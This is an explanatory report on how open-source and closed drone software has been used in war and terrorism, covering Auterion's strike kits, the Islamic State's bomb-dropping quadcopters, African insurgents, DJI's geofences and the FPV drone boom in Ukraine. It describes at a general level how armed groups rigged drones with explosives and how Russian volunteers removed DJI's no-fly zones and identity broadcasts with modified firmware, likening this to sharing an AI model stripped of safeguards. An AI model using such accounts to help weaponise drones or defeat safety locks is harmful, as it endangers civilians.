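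The AI chip is useful because jamming can cut an FPV drone's link to its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. With Auterion's software, the pilot selects a target and the drone steers itself for the last stretch, even without GPS or a radio link. In July 2025, Auterion announced 33,000 of these "strike kits" for Ukraine and gave the range as up to one kilometre (Auterion, 2025). The Pentagon backed the order with a $50 million contract, or about $1,500 a kit.

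A bigger order followed a year later. On 13 July 2026 Auterion (2026) announced the delivery of 50,000 Shrikes, FPV strike drones from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, each with a Skynode S. It described the customer only as a European NATO country. The German government was paying, according to a defence source cited in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). By 20 November the two companies had delivered more than 50,000 Shrikes and were planning a joint factory in Germany, according to a company statement in CPM Defence Network's *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture* (2026). Every drone from the factory will run AuterionOS.

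Auterion also makes larger weapons with Airlogix, another Ukrainian company. Auterion (2026) announced their first German contract in April, and production near Munich had started by September. The order is for more than 5,000 drones by mid-2027, and one of the two models can fly up to 1,500 kilometres. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, values the order at about €300 million, or just under €60,000 a drone. Lunden (2026), in *Airlogix and Auterion bag $300M AI-guided heavy strike drone deal*, gives the value as $300 million. The companies told Lunden that a human chooses every target and the software then takes over.

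Most of these numbers come from companies that benefit from looking large, but several governments are clearly paying for weapons that contain PX4. Those governments chose PX4 deliberately, and neither they nor Auterion would call this military use misuse.

The contribution of openness is harder to judge. Meier, who wrote PX4, could have built a closed autopilot instead. An open project brought outside contributors and support for more than 110 types of circuit board. It also suited American military buyers. DroneAnalyst notes that the Pentagon's innovation unit was already asking for open-source communication protocols in small drones, partly because they let a buyer switch between manufacturers.

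Firestorm, a Californian arms maker founded in 2022, is a clearer case. It has won over $100 million in US Air Force contracts, and its flight controllers run PX4. Its head of software had contributed to PX4 for years, so the company could perhaps have written its own autopilot, but starting with a finished one presumably got its aircraft flying much sooner.

### Two makers of flight controllers

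Holybro refuses to sell its flight controllers for weapons or for systems that only identify or locate targets. It also refuses to sell to Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and several other places under trade embargoes, and customers have to acknowledge the restrictions before they buy. The list covers Ukraine only in the territories that Russia occupies, but the weapons policy still bars sales to a Ukrainian unit that wants boards for strike drones.

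CubePilot, an Australian company, took the opposite position. Its chief executive, Philip Rowse, was one of the two directors who announced the split in 2016. The company sells mostly to civilian users, but in a July 2026 post it promised to keep supplying Ukraine with "whatever it takes". Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of "security incident"* (2026) quotes the same post: "We are proud to supply the guidance systems that punish the perpetrators".

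The licences don't explain this difference, because both companies make boards that can run either ArduPilot or PX4. A volunteer who follows ArduPilot's weapons rule may therefore be improving software that runs on CubePilot's boards in Ukraine. The Dronecode Foundation, whose members include Firestorm, added support for two more Holybro boards in 2025.

More than 40 manufacturers make boards for PX4, so when Holybro refuses an order, one of the others will probably take it. Holybro's sales ban would achieve more if the other manufacturers adopted it too, but CubePilot's statement makes that look unlikely. The ban also depends on resellers asking customers how they will use the boards, and on customers answering truthfully.

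### What the choice of licence changed

Auterion contributes a great deal to Dronecode's projects, including PX4, though BSD doesn't require it to. In 2025 it made 25% of all contributions to those projects and 39% of those to PX4, and it employed six of PX4's ten most active contributors. The Dronecode Foundation, whose board Meier chairs, presents this as evidence that the open-core model works. Its count includes comments and reviews as well as code, so it measures activity better than value. Even so, Auterion has not behaved quite as ArduPilot's developers expect companies to. They prefer copyleft because they think companies will keep improvements to themselves if they can.

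Auterion keeps other software closed, though, and sells it as additions to the open autopilot, which is close to what Anderson sketched in 2015. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion secures $130 million to scale AI defence software* reports that investors put $130 million into the company, with the US Department of War backing $25 million of it. ArduPilot also found companies willing to pay after it left Dronecode. drone.jp (2016) counted 20 partners by that November, each paying $1,000 a year.

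GPLv3 would not necessarily have prevented Auterion's business. The company would have had to give buyers the source code for its changes to the autopilot, and competitors might eventually have obtained it. But Auterion could probably have kept its targeting software closed by running it as a separate program, as 3D Robotics did with its camera feature.

The licence did not affect who could use the code in war. Ukraine attacked Russian bombers using ArduPilot, which is licensed under GPLv3, and Germany is buying Ukraine strike drones that run PX4, which has a BSD licence. The Dronecode Foundation points out that Auterion's work on PX4 benefits every user, "customer or not". The Russian forces fighting Auterion's customers benefit too, because they can download the same improvements for free.

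## The Islamic State's drones, 2014 to 2017, and the groups that followed

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had the best documented drone programme of any armed group, and open-source autopilots had very little to do with it. The group had to buy its drones through front companies, false names and smugglers, but by the spring of 2017 it was bombing its enemies from the air at least twice a day.

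### From filming to bombing

The Islamic State first used drones for filming, and in August 2014 it released drone footage of Tabqa, a Syrian air base it was about to capture. In October 2016 Kurdish soldiers in Iraq brought down one of its drones and took it back to their base to examine. A bomb hidden inside exploded there and killed two of them. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research centre at the US Military Academy, pointed out that this trick works only occasionally. On 24 January 2017 the group released a video of a method it could repeat every day, in which quadcopters hovered over tanks, parked vehicles and crowds, dropped small bombs on them and filmed the result.

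*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes the aircraft as shop-bought quadcopters with a cheap release mechanism and, usually, a grenade-sized munition. At the peak in spring 2017, the Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled 70 drones flying within 24 hours, 12 of them overhead at once, and said the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". The troops below could respond only with small arms.

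US military officials believed that the drone bombs killed a little more than a dozen people in all. At the lower rate, there would have been 180 attacks in three months, so most of them must have killed nobody. The bombs wounded many more people. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that drone attacks were sending at least ten patients a day to one hospital.

That toll also leaves out deaths from car bombs and mortars that the group guided with other drones. The National's *ISIL develops its drone tactics in the skies over Mosul* quotes an Iraqi special forces general, Haider Fadhil, on how operators followed a suicide car bomber by video and gave the driver directions by radio. Operators also used drones to watch where mortar shells landed so that the crew could correct its aim. The low toll is therefore better evidence about the drones' tiny bombs than about how useful the drones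 were.

### Sixteen suppliers in seven countries

Much of what is known about the group's purchases comes from an American court case. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Sujan and Ataul Sobuj, ran several technology companies under the name IBACS, based in Wales with an office in Dhaka. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they used the companies to buy equipment from nine firms in the United States and Canada, usually through PayPal and often under invented names such as "Peter Soren". Several deliveries went to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a border crossing that the Islamic State controlled.

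On 24 March 2015 Sujan ordered a set of drone parts for $1,376.09, to be sent to Sanliurfa. He ordered the same set from the same company 11 more times that day, for a total of more than $16,000. Rassler argues that the repetition and the address should have made the seller suspicious. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, believes that this phase of buying was for a project to counter American drones, so the parts were probably not for bombers. The orders are therefore better evidence of how easily the group could get parts than of how it built its own aircraft.

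A few checks worked. One seller cancelled an order for ten devices that detect GPS trackers because it would ship only to the address on the PayPal account. Turkish officials held a delivery of ten flight computer kits for rockets and sent it back. But the purchases appear to have been legal, and most sellers had no obvious reason to refuse the orders.

The finished quadcopters came from other sellers. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, used the serial numbers of nine drones recovered in the field to identify seven retailers, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. None of them was among the brothers' nine suppliers, so Rassler counts at least 16 companies in seven countries. Someone bought one of the drones through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in the United Kingdom, though the buyer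 could have disguised the location. Investigators found it in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards.

### What the software contributed

The armed quadcopters were ready-made consumer drones from companies such as China's DJI, and their flight software was closed. The group did not need to read or change the software, because a drone that hovers steadily enough for photography can also drop a grenade. It also had several models to choose from. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016) identified at least 32 models in the conflict, eight of them hobby drones.

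The homemade planes are more likely to have run open-source software. The group built them because a quadcopter could fly for only about 20 minutes, or less with a load. Popular Science's *What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones* describes an abandoned workshop in Ramadi, in western Iraq, with plywood fuselages, foam wings and a gyroscope sold by a Turkish distributor. Some of the planes were well made. Armament Research Services' *Islamic State unmanned aerial vehicle shot down in Iraq* reports that one shot down by Iraqi forces had tape on its nose and the front edges of its wings, which suggests that the builders expected it to fly many times.

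By 2015 either ArduPilot or PX4 could have flown such a plane along a planned route. The Combating Terrorism Center obtained 21 of the group's drone documents from that year, found near Mosul University. They include a standard mission form with a space for the coordinates of points on the route. An autopilot could have used those coordinates, but so could a pilot who steered by video and checked the plane's position on a screen. The investigators in Ramadi found no flight controllers, so they could not tell what software the planes used. Rassler, writing in 2018, knew of no demonstrated case of the group flying a pre-programmed drone.

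None of these investigators names an open-source autopilot as the software on an Islamic State aircraft. Evidence of one would probably explain little about the bombing. The group showed armed planes in its videos, but according to International Review's *Islamic State's Armed Drone Program*, only the quadcopters are confirmed to have dropped bombs in combat. The planes were mainly useful for watching from further away. On one mission form, the operator recorded a distance of about eight kilometres from the launch point.

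### Factories, forms and territory

The Islamic State managed a hundred drone bombings a month mostly because of how it was organised. Few others did, though anyone with a credit card could buy a quadcopter in 2016. The group put its drones under a Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, which already made rockets and mortars to common specifications and had inspectors check them. Drone operators filled in a four-page form for each flight. They ticked one of six mission types, including "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane", completed an equipment checklist, and recorded whether the mission had succeeded. The surviving forms date from 2015, so the group was planning armed flights at least a year before it killed anyone with a drone.

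The organisation in turn depended on territory. Control of cities such as Mosul gave the group factories, machine tools, captured explosives, and places where pilots could practise. The group could also replace drones that crashed or were shot down, and captured accounts show that it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. A five-person cell in a rented flat could have copied the release mechanism, but it could not have sustained the same pace of attacks.

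The Islamic State's campaign relied on ready-made quadcopters, and the group reached the scale it did because it held territory and had central manufacturing. Its homemade planes added surveillance at longer range. The bombing would have gone ahead in much the same way if nobody had ever published an open autopilot.

### Why the campaign collapsed

In September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of Islamic State drones. Sightings are not the same as attacks, but most attacks involve a sighting, so the steep fall since the spring was real.

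Iraqi forces retook Mosul that July. Over the summer US aircraft destroyed the Islamic State's drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom the US military held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. Fadhil said that Iraqi troops shot down many of the drones and jammed the control frequencies of others. Around the same time, the Pentagon began a $700 million programme to develop defences against small drones, and DJI blocked its products from flying over much of the area, though the group reportedly found ways around the block.

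The arrests of the suppliers are easier to rule out as the main cause of the decline. An air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and within days police in Britain and Bangladesh had arrested several associates, ten months before the first deaths from an Islamic State drone. Sobuj moved to Spain, set up a company under a new name and carried on until Spanish police arrested him on 22 September 2017, when the drones had already largely disappeared. The arrests may have cost the group money and delayed its work, but they did not prevent or end the campaign. Rassler suspects that the group had other supply networks that nobody has yet identified.

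Loss of territory is the most convincing explanation, because the workshops, stocks and pilots were all in places the group was losing. But the air strikes helped take those places, and nobody can say how long the drones would have lasted under only one of these pressures.

### Imitators and the Houthi exception

In April 2017 Iraqi forces, who had been targets of the bomb-dropping quadcopter, were among the first to copy it. That October Mexican police arrested four men with a rifle and a drone rigged to drop an explosive. Over the next few years Islamic State and al-Qaeda affiliates in Africa used commercial drones, mostly for scouting and filming. Hamas used drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation towers and cameras in its attack of 7 October 2023. In Syria the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham opened drone workshops with 3D printers and flew FPV drones in the offensive that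 overthrew the government in late 2024.

Most of this activity used the Islamic State's method with funding from other sources. From 2018 to 2024, more groups had drones, but few did anything with them the Islamic State had not already done or attempted.

The Houthis, who control much of north-western Yemen, had drones that could fly much farther than the eight kilometres recorded for the Islamic State. In 2018 they claimed to have hit Dubai's airport, about 1,200 kilometres away, with a drone called the Samad-3. In February 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the range of their longest-range model, a version of Iran's Shahed 136, at 2,500 kilometres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards supplied the Houthis with designs, technical help and training. The Houthis also bought commercial parts on the world market, as the Islamic State had, but they put them into aircraft that a state had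 already designed and tested.

The Houthis are therefore a poor example of what public technology can do. Stricter retailers might have kept some engines or electronics from them, but they would still have had the designs and the Iranian advisers.

### Has the war in Ukraine ended the plateau?

By early 2025, Ukraine and Russia were building small drones by the million, which lowered prices and spread skills. Terrorism analysts therefore predicted that armed groups would get more drones, including faster ones that were harder to stop and others with a longer range.

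The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, fits the prediction best. It is fighting Mali's army and the Russian paramilitaries who support it. The FLA's spokesman said that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023 (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*). Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that the country supports illegal armed groups. The FLA's forces first attacked with drones in July 2024, about ten months after the course.

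Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* that the FLA hit a Russian convoy in June 2025 with an FPV drone carrying an anti-tank warhead. By July the group reportedly had drones controlled through a long optical fibre instead of a radio link, so they could not be jammed. They also describe an attack on 11 March 2026, in which the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system shot down most of the first wave but failed against the second.

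Lyammouri and Milnes know of only three other forces outside the region that have launched so many drones together: Hezbollah, Hamas and Myanmar's armed opposition. Hezbollah and Hamas had years of Iranian help, but the Myanmar opposition did not, so an attack on that scale no longer requires a patron like Iran. The drones in these attacks, which are often called swarms, don't have to communicate with one another or make any decisions.

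JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, is a less clear case. It has carried out far more attacks than the FLA. Its drone attacks began in September 2023 with two bombs that failed to explode, and by April 2025 it was flying drones into targets. Lyammouri and Milnes found in July 2026 that JNIM had shown no new ability for over a year and mostly dropped bombs, which lets it reuse the drone. Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues in November that JNIM had increased its one-way attacks during 2026. The two accounts may describe different months. In September, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), JNIM's one-way drones struck a military drone base at Sévaré, in central Mali.

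The number of attacks is still small compared with the Islamic State's. The African figures below come from ACLED, an organisation that counts incidents in armed conflicts, and were reported by Corey-Boulet and colleagues. The monthly averages are the totals divided by the number of months.

| Group | Period | Drone attacks | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | Peak in spring 2017 | – | 60 to more than 100 |
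| JNIM | September 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 187 | About 5 |
| JNIM, the FLA and its predecessors | September 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 | About 6 |
| Islamic State West Africa Province | 2024 to mid-November 2026 | 15 | Fewer than 1 |

Comparing one group's peak with another's average exaggerates the gap, and ACLED may miss attacks in remote areas. Even so, in its busiest months the Islamic State may have carried out well over a third as many attacks as JNIM and the FLA did together in more than three years. Each drone has to be smuggled across the desert, and Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones is probably holding the African groups back, since their skills are already good enough for more damaging attacks.

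Home production could ease that shortage. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights mainly in north-eastern Nigeria, used to loot its drones and now makes them in its own workshops, according to a think tank report covered in ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026). No foreign state backs the group. The report describes production on a commercial scale, which is hard to reconcile with 15 recorded attacks unless ISWAP is stockpiling drones or using most of them for scouting. In one early assault, described by the Institute for Security Studies, the group used four drones armed with locally made grenades and injured at least five soldiers.

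The African groups have also faced fewer countermeasures than the Islamic State did. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of 245 incidents. Some of the attackers' apparent progress is therefore due to the lack of jamming.

Drone skills have also spread to criminals in Latin America. Ginn and Goodwin (2025), in *Crime by Drone*, cite reports that a Mexican cartel sent a member to fight in Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, and that fibre-controlled drones have reached Mexican gangs. They also record a 2025 attack in Colombia in which criminals used a drone to bring down a helicopter on a mission to destroy coca crops, killing all 12 officers on board. US officials attributed a similar number of deaths to the Islamic State's whole bombing campaign. Ginn and Goodwin still expect criminals to use drones mainly for smuggling and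 surveillance, where the profits are higher and the flying is easier.

On this evidence the forecast was about half right. A few groups have surpassed the Islamic State in skill, speed and the size of single attacks, but none of the African groups has matched its pace. Knowledge often spread through people, such as the FLA's instructors and the cartel's recruit. UN experts also reported that the Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches. Lawfare, a website on law and security, attributes the spread partly to cheaper drones and to ready-made release mechanisms sold by some online shops.

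The change of aircraft probably brought a change of software too. The Islamic State's quadcopters ran closed code, whereas most FPV drones probably run Betaflight, which is open source. The FLA's drones in Mali probably run open-source software too if they are typical FPV drones, but the group's spokesman would not say which drones it flies, and no investigator has published the firmware from one.

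## DJI: closed drones with locks set by the maker

DJI, the Chinese company that made some of the Islamic State's quadcopters, sells about 70 to 80% of the world's ready-made drones, according to *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022). DJI can refuse to sell a drone, and because it controls its closed flight software, it can also change how a drone behaves after selling it. ArduPilot's developers can do neither, so DJI's record gives some idea of the control they gave up by publishing their code.

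### How the locks work

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. The drone compares its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. Fortune (2015) reported that the app warns a pilot who approaches a restricted area, and that the drone will not enter it. Some zones are stricter than others, as Murison explained in *DJI GeoFences Parts of Iraq and Syria After Isis Attacks* (2017). In some, the pilot only has to read a warning. Others require permission through a DJI account, and pilots cannot lift the block around sites such as military bases. DJI staff reviewed requests for exceptions, and an answer could take several days.

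Owners have to contact DJI when they activate a drone. In May 2017 the company announced that owners would have to log in before using their drones normally, so that it could install current firmware and apply local rules. According to Rassler, if an owner refused, the drone would send no live video and would fly no more than 50 metres from the pilot and 30 metres high. These restrictions would make it nearly useless for an attack. But an owner can disguise their location when logging in, or activate a drone and give it to somebody else.

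DJI's drones also broadcast their identity and position by radio to a receiver called AeroScope. DJI had described these messages as encrypted, but Bender showed that they were not and built a working detector from inexpensive radio equipment. The similar American standard, Remote ID, requires a drone to send its identifier, position, heading and speed, and it has no cryptographic protection either, according to *UAV Traffic Management* (2022). The broadcasts help people on the ground, who in a war may be enemy soldiers, to find the drone, but they don't stop it from flying.

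| Control | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Flights in listed areas | GPS reception, a current map and unmodified firmware |
| Activation | Normal use by someone who won't log in | Truthful details, and no later change of owner |
| Position broadcast | Nothing directly | A receiver nearby and unmodified firmware |
| Refusal to sell | New purchases from DJI and its dealers | Dealers who obey |

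### The no-fly zone over Mosul

DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly map between 24 and 27 February 2017, as Iraqi forces advanced into western Mosul. The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* reports that Kevin Finisterre, an engineer at a counter-drone company, found the dates in the software. DJI's spokesman, Adam Lisberg, would not say whether a government had asked for the change. Rassler cites a press report that the US-led coalition tried to cover all of Mosul with a no-fly zone for commercial drones. This was presumably the same measure, because the coalition would have needed the manufacturer's help.

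The same press report said that the Islamic State got around the zone by altering the drones' software or blocking their GPS reception. Rassler was not sure that these methods worked. VICE's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* reported that pilots could also avoid the lock by skipping the update, and that at least one company sold chips that disabled the zones.

The timing suggests that the zone achieved little. The Islamic State's bombing peaked in the spring, after DJI had changed the map. As late as June, a soldier fighting the group near Raqqa, Syria, told French journalists that drones had bombed his unit three times that morning and that he expected 15 or 16 attacks by evening. Still, there might have been more attacks without the zone, and some of the drones were not made by DJI.

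The zone also applied to journalists, aid workers and the Iraqi forces fighting the Islamic State, some of whom flew the same drones. Lisberg told VICE that attackers were trying to defeat "a system that was not designed to be undefeatable", and that DJI had probably lost customers to companies without such limits. DJI nonetheless issued a firmware update that August to stop owners from hacking past the locks, as Murison reported in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (2017).

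### Ukraine's request and the halt in sales

On 12 March 2022, in the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to DJI's founder, Frank Wang. DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine's request to block Russians* (2022) reproduces the exchange. Fedorov asked DJI to map all its products working in Ukraine and to block those activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. The block would have grounded many Russian drones while leaving most Ukrainian ones able to fly.

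DJI answered that it didn't have the data. It also could not deactivate individual drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine calls on Chinese drone maker DJI to stop use by Russia*. It offered to geofence the whole country if Ukraine formally asked, but warned that the block would affect everyone and would not work on drones whose owners stayed offline. Ukraine had good reason to hesitate, because its own army flew DJI drones and Finnish volunteers had just sent it 140 more.

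Fedorov also wrote that Russian troops had AeroScope receivers with a range of up to 50 kilometres. DJI replied that the drones' broadcast, which these receivers pick up, "cannot be turned off". So a feature DJI had promoted as a help to the authorities could reveal Ukrainian drones to the Russian army.

On 26 April 2022 DJI announced that it would "temporarily suspend all business activities in Russia and Ukraine" while it reviewed its legal compliance (DJI, 2022). Lisberg gave Fortune a different reason: "to help ensure no one uses our drones in combat" (Gordon, 2022). A spokesperson quoted in Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022) would not explain the halt but said the review covered China's Export Control Law, among others.

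The announcement named only two countries, and Belarus, Russia's ally and neighbour, was not one of them. It did not affect drones that people in those two countries already owned.

### Resale through Belarus

In May 2022, within weeks of the halt, the Belarusian defence ministry decided to buy 56 DJI quadcopters for about $700,000 from Hobi-Park, a Minsk company that also sold to Russia. BIC's *Support under the radar* (2025), an investigation based on shipment records, estimates that 14 Belarusian companies sold about $34 million of drones to Russia between 2022 and June 2025.

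Much of that money had nothing to do with DJI. Nearly $12 million paid for 28 unmanned helicopters from one Belarusian manufacturer, and another local manufacturer's sales came to $3.1 million. That leaves at most about $19 million for resold foreign drones. Hobi-Park accounted for $14.3 million of the total. In 2022 alone, it shipped 2,827 drones, including 743 of DJI's folding Mavic quadcopters, and its profit was nearly 27 times the previous year's.

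BIC found no apparent military ties for most of Hobi-Park's customers. But the biggest customer, Positron, bought 1,026 drones for almost $7 million, and its owner also owns a company registered to make weapons and ammunition. Another customer, which works with a subsidiary of the Kalashnikov arms group, bought Mavics until January 2025.

DJI described Hobi-Park as an official dealer in 2023, and a Hobi-Park manager told BIC in 2025 that it still was one. DJI said that all its distributors sign export control agreements and promise not to divert products to restricted parties. Such a promise offers little protection if breaking it is very profitable and nobody checks the shipments.

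DJI may eventually have become stricter. One of Hobi-Park's owners said that the company was no longer selling anything to Russia. An employee told a BIC journalist, who was posing as a customer, that DJI was not very eager to work with Belarusians and that Hobi-Park was moving its customers to Autel, another Chinese drone maker.

### Firmware without the limits

In July 2023 a Russian volunteer group released modified firmware, called 1001, for the Mavic 3. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, let the drone fly without GPS, and stopped it from broadcasting its identity. In March 2022, DJI had told Ukraine that nobody could turn the broadcast off. The change is permanent, so DJI cannot undo it with a later update.

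The group says it had modified more than 90,000 drones by August 2024 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by DroneXL (2024), doubts the earlier figure, and outsiders cannot check either one. Shakirov thinks both are possible, because 500 drones a day would mean only one or two for each of the group's 400 or more service centres. *Moving Targets*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center, provides other evidence that the practice is common. It describes soldiers in Ukraine using Mavics modified "on an industrial scale" to hide their identity and location.

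Closed code made the modification much harder than it would have been on an open autopilot. An ArduPilot or PX4 user can leave the geofence off, but the Russian volunteers had to defeat DJI's protections and adapt their work to several models. By July 2025 they had reached version 53 of their firmware. Once the firmware existed, a soldier needed only to take a drone to a service centre, where a technician installed it from a special laptop. AI developers face a similar problem when somebody shares a model with its safeguards removed.

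The volunteers did not publish their firmware, apparently to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians. They distributed it to the laptops from a central server. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that in July 2025 unidentified attackers broke into the system, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the servers down. The group told its service centres to disconnect. Shakirov estimates that the pause could have delayed 500 to 560 modified drones a day, though Russian units had other ways to modify them. A public download would have been much harder to interrupt, but the Ukrainians could have used it too.

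### DJI removes its own locks

On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings on most of its consumer and business drones (DJI, 2025). A pilot near an airport now gets an alert in the app and can keep flying, although the law may still forbid it. DJI had started making the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024. DJI's 2025 announcement did not cover Iraq or Syria.

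In *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool*, DJI argued that regulators had never required geofencing and had chosen Remote ID instead. It added that a pilot could get instant official approval to fly near an airport but still have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, and that rescue services had the same problem. This is a reasonable objection to letting a manufacturer overrule the aviation authorities. DJI's claim that geofencing was purely educational is less convincing, because the old zones kept drones on the ground. They probably prevented some careless flights that a warning may not prevent.

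DJI also said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but it had only about a year of experience there and published no figures. The company removed the American zones through the same kind of update it had used to add the Iraqi ones. A maker with this kind of remote control can remove safeguards as well as add them, and users who relied on them have no say.

### What the controls stopped

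After these measures, Russian forces in southern Ukraine continued to attack civilians with Chinese quadcopters. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 apparently deliberate strikes on civilians and civilian property in two parts of the Kherson area. Local officials counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones there between May and mid-December 2024. Researchers identified drones from DJI, Autel and a Russian group in videos of the attacks.

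Autel told Human Rights Watch that it had geofenced both Russia and Ukraine, which DJI had not done. Yet Human Rights Watch confirmed Autel drones in two of the Kherson attacks. Someone evidently got past the geofence, though two attacks are little evidence of how many flights it prevented. Autel also said it had done no business with Russian clients since February 2022, but DroneDJ's *Autel decries military use of drones; doesn't deny Russian rebranding* (2023) cites a New York Times figure of about $2 million for Autel's sales in Russia since the invasion. Resellers could account for those sales.

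DJI told Human Rights Watch that it could not monitor its drones or disable them remotely, and that monitoring would violate its customers' privacy. It therefore has much less control over a drone after activation. A DJI drone is more like a downloaded AI model than a hosted one, because it does its computing on board and does not need the company's permission for each flight. DJI could design drones that had to contact a server before take-off, but they would be useless in places without internet, and any government with influence over DJI could ground another country's drones.

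The locks probably worked best on people who had little wish to break them, such as a hobbyist who didn't know about a nearby airport. Nobody has published a count of the flights they prevented. They caused extra work and some delay for an army with volunteer programmers and money to pay resellers, which is more than ArduPilot's licence could do.

Human Rights Watch wants drone companies to collect reports of unlawful attacks, pass them on to their dealers, and require the dealers by contract to restrict what they sell to customers involved in those attacks. It did not recommend a remote off switch. DJI has more leverage over dealers than over drones already in use, because every dealer needs new stock from the factory.

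## Betaflight and ExpressLRS: racing-drone software changed by both sides in Ukraine

The Russian volunteers who modify FPV drones had an easier start than those who unlocked DJI's Mavics, because hobbyists had already published the source code for FPV software. In early 2026, a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces described the FPV volunteers' work in an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences (KKrVA). According to the article, an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides in Ukraine rely on open-source software such as Betaflight, which stabilises the aircraft, and ExpressLRS, which carries the pilot's commands by radio.

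### From the pilot's sticks to the motors

An FPV pilot wears video goggles and steers with two sticks on a hand controller, which converts each stick's position into a number. ExpressLRS sends these numbers to a receiver on the drone up to 1,000 times a second. The receiver passes them to the flight controller, where Betaflight treats them as desired turning rates and adjusts the motors with the same kind of feedback loop as ArduPilot. The software does not need the drone's position, because the pilot can see on the video where the drone is.

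ExpressLRS dates from 2018 and, like Betaflight, has a GPLv3 licence, according to its Wikipedia article. *What Is ExpressLRS (ELRS)?*, a guide by the British drone shop Unmanned Tech, gives a delay of 2 to 4 milliseconds and a range of more than ten kilometres. Receivers start at under £15 and work with radios from all the major manufacturers. The shop says most pilots prefer ExpressLRS to closed systems such as Crossfire because it is cheaper and gets updates faster.

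Both programs come with limits suited to hobby flying. ExpressLRS keeps to radio bands that hobbyists may legally use, and hops between channels within them in an order known to both the transmitter and receiver. When the radio signal is lost, Betaflight's failsafe can stop the motors and let the drone drop, bring it down under a fixed amount of power, or fly it home by GPS, depending on how the owner has set it. Usually the motors stop within seconds, because a light drone that falls on grass does less harm than one that flies on into a crowd.

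### Why armies took up racing drones

In July 2022 a Ukrainian pilot flew a small drone several kilometres to a Russian-controlled village and through the doors of a hut with soldiers inside. Euromaidan Press (2024) dates the military FPV drone to that flight. Much of the drone's appeal was its price, which is $300 to $400 according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy. It could also partly make up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells.

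Drones that destroy themselves on their first flight need cheap software as well as cheap motors. Betaflight and ExpressLRS are free, and they run on boards and receivers from many manufacturers, so a workshop that runs out of one part can often use another without retraining its pilots. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, argues that Ukraine's flexible, often modular designs allow it to adapt quickly.

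Ukraine and Russia now build FPV drones by the million. In the table below, the 2022 figure comes from Just Security and the 2024 figure from *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). Ukraine's defence minister gave the 2025 figure in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). The Ukrainian figure for 2026 is an estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. The figure for Russia's 2026 plan comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky, in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff said this was three million more than in 2025, which implies a Russian figure of about four million for that year.

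| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 made | – |
| 2024 | More than 2 million made | – |
| 2025 | About 3 million delivered to the armed forces | About 4 million made |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million made (estimate) | 7.3 million planned |

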